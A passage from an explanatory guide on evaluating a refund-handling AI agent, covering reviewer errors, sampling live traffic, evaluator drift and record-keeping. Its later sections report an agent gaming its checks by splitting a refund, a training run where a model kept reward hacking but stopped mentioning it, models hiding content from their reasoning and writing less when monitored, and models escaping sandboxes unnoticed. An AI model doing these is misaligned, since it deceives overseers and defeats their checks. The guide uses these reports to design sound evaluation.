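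The figures from *ParaAgent* and *ToolRobustBench* are therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform on refunds, where the policy, tools and typical mistakes are different. They are more useful as examples of how to design a check. A company needs labels for its own agent, and some new ones whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the criterion. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the grading system is robust, but that depends on someone noticing when the agent starts to fail in different ways.

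### When the reviewers are wrong

Every calculation so far treats the reviewers' labels as correct. If the judge finds a fault that both reviewers missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm. Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, as Gurram found when annotators who hadn't seen the tool results agreed on the wrong verdict.

The obvious remedy is to reread the disputed sessions. In the example, the judge failed eight sessions that the reviewers had passed. If five of those do contain a fault, the number of failures rises from 40 to 45 and the number the judge caught rises from 24 to 29, so its detection rate goes from 60% to 64%.

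However, rereading only the disputes favours the judge, because it misses any faults in the 152 sessions that both the judge and the reviewers passed. The company should also reread a random sample of those. If it rereads 38, a quarter of them, and finds one fault, there are probably about four in the whole group. The judge would then have caught 29 of 49 failures, or 59%. That would cancel the apparent improvement, though an estimate based on a single fault is very rough.

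The person who rereads the sessions should not know which ones are disputed or who gave which verdict. Otherwise they may defend a colleague or defer to the judge. They should also have evidence the first reviewers lacked, such as the ledger or a program that recalculates the refund.

The next step depends on why the reviewers were wrong:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| They overlooked something in the trace | Correct the label and recalculate the judge's error rates |
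| The trace or ledger was incomplete | Supply the missing evidence and label the affected sessions again |
| They understood the criterion differently from its author | Reword it, label all the sessions again and retest the judge on new ones |
| They applied the policy correctly, but the policy is unreasonable | Keep the label and raise the matter with the person responsible for the policy |

Fatigue is one reason reviewers overlook things, and Anthropic lists it among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. Short sittings help, and so does giving each reviewer the sessions in a different random order, so that the same sessions don't always come last. The company testing the evaluator can also include a few sessions with planted errors, such as an $86 refund for a $68 kettle. A reviewer who misses one late in the afternoon probably needs a break, and someone should check the labels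 from the end of that sitting.

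## Running evaluators on live traffic

Suppose the refund agent goes live and handles 10,000 sessions a day. None of them has a stored answer, and there are too many for people to read.

### Checks that need no stored answer

When a user creates a custom judge that needs a reference, AWS detects this and keeps the judge off live traffic. A company whose judges all need references would have to monitor the released agent with new judges that it has never compared with human reviewers. It should write some judges that don't need references and test them before release.

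Format checks, policy checks, comparisons between parts of the record and the custom judge for refund amounts all still work.

Live traffic also produces evidence that tests lack, though it often arrives late. A bank may reject a payment, or a customer may write again about the same order. If the company asks for damaged goods back, a program can compare the returned items with the refund. If only a kettle came back, the comparison would show that an $86 refund was too large. Anthropic lists ground truth about how agents actually perform as an advantage of monitoring live systems, and the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. The two are compatible because the company can see what the agent did but has no reference answers to grade it against.

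The software also has to determine when a session is over. AWS's *Rule*, which describes the settings for live evaluation, uses a timeout. If the timeout is 15 minutes and a customer pauses for 20 minutes to look for an order number, the evaluator may judge only part of the conversation and fail the agent for not finishing. A longer timeout avoids this but delays every alarm.

### How many sessions to sample

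LLM judges cost money on every session, so a company may prefer to run them on a random sample. The margin of error for a pass rate p, measured on n sessions, is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If each session has a probability v of containing a violation, the chance that the sample contains none is:

chance of no violation = (1 − v)ⁿ

A 2% sample of 10,000 sessions has 200 sessions. With a pass rate of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, the sample has none on 82% of days:

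| Sample | Sessions a day | Margin around 80% | Chance of no violation in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7.8 points | 90% |
| 2% | 200 | 5.5 points | 82% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 37% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 0.7% |

A 2% sample is therefore enough to track the general pass rate but poor at finding rare violations. The company would need 15 days to sample 3,000 sessions, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one violation. By then the agent would have committed about 150. The judge may also miss violations in the sample. If it catches 60% of them, the chance of catching none on a given day rises from 82% to 89%.

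Daily scores also need cautious reading. The margin for the difference between two days is about 7.8 points, so a fall from 80% to 74% may be chance. These margins cover only random sampling error, and correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors widens them. AWS offers real-time alerts, but setting many of them can lead to more false alarms. If a company runs 20 evaluators and each raises an alarm when its daily score leaves a 95% range, the company should expect about one false alarm a day.

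Code that compares two fields costs very little to run, so the company can run it on all 10,000 sessions and find every violation that the code recognises. In AWS's service, all the evaluators in one configuration share the same sampling and filtering rules, so the company would need one configuration to run code on 100% of sessions and another to run judges on 2%. Two configurations are well below the default limit of 1,000 per region given in AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*.

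The same page gives a limit of 1 million tokens per minute for each account in large regions. Suppose ten judges each use 6,000 tokens per session. Judging all 10,000 sessions would take 600 million tokens, well below the 1.44 billion that the limit allows in a day. But if a fifth of the sessions ended within one hour, judging them immediately would take 2 million tokens per minute, twice the limit. The company could still judge every session if it accepted some delay, so cost is the main constraint for most of the day.

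The sampling unit also affects which sessions appear in the sample. *Rule* describes a percentage of agent traces, which in AWS's terms are single turns. Elsewhere, AWS describes a percentage of agent requests, and its *Evaluation types* refers to session sampling. If the software drew individual turns at 2%, a ten-turn session would have an 18% chance of contributing at least one turn, compared with 2% for a one-turn session. Long conversations, which often include the troubled ones, would then be overrepresented. Comparing the average length of sampled sessions with that of all sessions would show whether this is happening.

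Sometimes the company will want a larger share of certain sessions. Suppose 20% of sessions involve a refund and 60% of those pass, while 85% of the others pass. The overall pass rate is 80%, and a plain sample of 200 contains only about 40 refunds. The company could use filters, of which AWS allows up to five in a rule, to sample 100 refund sessions and 100 others. That gives a better estimate for refunds, but the simple average of the 200 would be 72.5%. To recover the overall rate, the company has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

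0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%

### Which sessions people should read

In the audit of four benchmarks by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts took about 10.8 minutes per run. At that speed, one reviewer can read about 40 sessions in a little over seven hours. The company might divide them like this:

| Why a person reads the session | Example | Sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from code | The refund equals the total of an order with several items | 15 |
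| Disagreement | The judge passes the refund amount, but the customer complains about it | 10 |
| "Cannot tell" | The trace lacks the refund amount | 5 |
| Random choice from all sessions | Any session, including one that every evaluator passed | 10 |

The code alarm would send the kettle session to the reviewer. Without the alarm, the session would probably go unread if the judges saw only a 2% sample.

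On days with more than 15 alarms, the company could run its judge for refund amounts on all the flagged sessions and send the reviewer those that fail. The company should also send a few that pass, because if the judge catches only 60% of failures, the reviewer would otherwise miss the other 40%. It should leave these extra verdicts out of the pass rate from the random sample, because it chose these sessions for being suspicious.

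The reviewer should read the ten random sessions even on busy days, because they offer the best chance of finding a failure that no evaluator covers, such as an agent ignoring a customer's report of an electric shock. Over 30 days, they also give an estimate of the pass rate that doesn't depend on any judge, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if the rate is 80%. If all 40 sessions are mixed together without showing why each one is there, the reviewer is less likely to look for faults only in the sessions that set off an alarm.

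In its guide, Anthropic similarly advises teams to go through user feedback constantly, read a sample of transcripts every week and investigate further when needed. When a reviewer confirms a new kind of failure, the team can add it to the test cases for the next release.

### Why scores move when the agent stays the same

If the judge's pass rate falls from 80% to 70% during a month in which nobody changed the agent, the evaluator may have changed. AWS promises to keep improving its built-in evaluators, and a judge that gets better at finding faults will lower the score. AWS also chooses the model and manages upgrades for the evaluators it hosts from outside libraries, and users can't select a version.

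A derived evaluator keeps the judge model fixed, but a revised prompt could still change its verdicts. With a custom judge, the company controls both the model and the prompt, at least until the provider withdraws the model.

The requests may also have changed. With the pass rates above, if refunds rise from 20% to 60% of sessions after a holiday, the overall rate becomes:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 85% = 70%

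An agent's overall score on live traffic can fall by ten points because the mix of requests has changed, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. The company can check for this by comparing the pass rate for each kind of request before and after the drop.

To find out whether the evaluator has changed, the company can rerun it on a fixed set of labelled traces. The agent has already finished these sessions, so neither its current behaviour nor today's customers can affect the result:

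| Score on the fixed set | Score on live traffic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The evaluator changed, perhaps along with something else |
| Unchanged | Changed | The requests changed, or the agent or one of its tools did |
| Changed | Unchanged | The evaluator changed, and another change hid the effect |

If the pass rate has fallen within one kind of request but results on the fixed set have not changed, the company can rerun the agent on its frozen test cases. A lower pass rate there would suggest that the cause is the agent's model or tools, which a supplier may have updated without the company's involvement.

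Reusing the same traces also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the fixed set has 200 traces, and since last month 12 verdicts have changed from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass. The score has fallen by five points. A drop of that size between two separate samples could easily be chance. But if the judge's verdicts on the same traces were only varying at random, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

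The company can then use the human labels to check whether the change is an improvement. If reviewers had failed nine of the 12 traces that the judge now fails, the new version is mostly right, and the company should keep it. The company should then re-estimate the judge's error rates and mark the date of the change on the dashboard. It could also run the new version on last month's sample, so that the same version has scored both months.

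AWS's batch evaluation suits these reruns. According to Classmethod, the user can specify past sessions by identifier or time range, and the service retrieves them from Amazon's log store. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it will lose its fixed set of sessions too. It should keep its own copies, which it can submit directly through AWS's on-demand evaluation.

A fixed set of labelled traces reveals little about failures that appeared after the company collected it. New labelled traces should go into a separate set so that scores on the old one remain comparable over time.

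### What to store with each verdict

A customer or auditor may question a verdict months later. To repeat it, a reviewer needs the evidence and the rules as they were on the day. The kettle session shows what could go wrong if part of the record is missing:

| Record | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Trace, with tool arguments and results | Nobody can see that the agent sent $86 |
| Outcome, as the ledger stood at the time | The company recovers the $18, and the ledger now shows a net refund of $68 |
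| Version of the policy | The approval limit falls from $100 to $80, and a refund that needed no approval looks like a violation |
| Evaluator's prompt or code | The reviewer doesn't know whether the criterion referred to the list price or to what the customer paid |
| Judge model and its settings | Another model interprets the same prompt differently |
| Judge's reason | The reviewer has to search the whole trace for the step that decided the verdict |

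The company should record how it chose each session, along with any outside figure that the evaluator used. Without a record of how sessions were chosen, a later analyst might mix sessions that triggered an alarm with randomly chosen ones and get the wrong pass rate.

A company that uses a built-in evaluator may not have its prompt. AWS supplies the date and time each evaluator was last updated, which the company can store with the verdict. A later reviewer could then see that the evaluator had changed, but could not run the old version. They could still use the stored evidence to judge whether the agent met the criterion, which matters more than reproducing the evaluator's output.

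Traces contain personal data, so keeping all of them indefinitely is hard to justify. The company could keep full records of failures and labelled sessions for longer than routine passes, and remove details that aren't needed to check any criterion. It should replace each customer's name with a different code and use that code throughout the trace, so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent refunded the same person it verified.

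### Tuning an agent to its evaluators

Once a dashboard displays a score, people will try to raise it. They may rewrite the agent's instructions until more sessions pass, or train its model on the evaluator's verdicts. Either method can produce an agent that scores higher without doing the job better. Anthropic advises developers to design graders so that passing requires solving the problem, but few evaluators fully meet that standard.

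If the company tunes its agent to avoid the alarm for refunds that equal an order's total, the agent might learn to check which item the customer means. It might instead learn to send $68 and $18 as separate refunds, which would still overpay the customer but would not trigger the alarm, because neither equals the $86 total. A check that the ledger contains exactly one refund would catch this, if the company still ran it.

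Google encountered a related problem in training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, where a model earns a high training score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

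| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An evaluator that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while hacking became more common. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The number it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, less than the drop in suspicious words suggested.

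In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result is a good reason not to train or select an agent based on how innocent its reasoning looks.

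The company can keep some measurements out of the tuning and use them to check whether the agent has improved. The reviewers' verdicts and the ledger are good choices, as long as nobody uses them to choose between versions. If the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 92% while the pass rate in random human reviews stays at about 80%, the agent has probably learned to pass the judge's checks without doing its job better. An evaluator that has influenced the agent can still detect problems, but its score is no longer independent evidence of progress.

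### Written reasoning as evidence

Some agents' traces include the model's written reasoning, which can help a reviewer understand a mistake. If the refund agent wrote "The customer is returning the order", the reviewer would know that the agent had misread the message, not miscalculated the price. But the reasoning may leave out what determined the agent's actions.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

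One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Working out a refund is much easier, so an agent could do it without leaving any calculation for a reviewer to check.

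Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models do this unprompted. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

An evaluator that sees only an agent's actions can also miss problems. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, recent models escaped without alerting an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These models had their safeguards turned off and were trying to escape, so the results provide little evidence about agents doing ordinary customer service.

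For most refund criteria, the order lookup, the refund call and the ledger are enough to decide the verdict without the agent's reasoning. A statement such as "I have checked the price" should never replace that evidence, and a session should not pass just because the reasoning mentions no problem. Motive is harder to judge. If a reviewer has to decide whether the agent noticed the overpayment and chose not to mention it, and the reasoning shows no sign of this, the only supported answer is "cannot tell".
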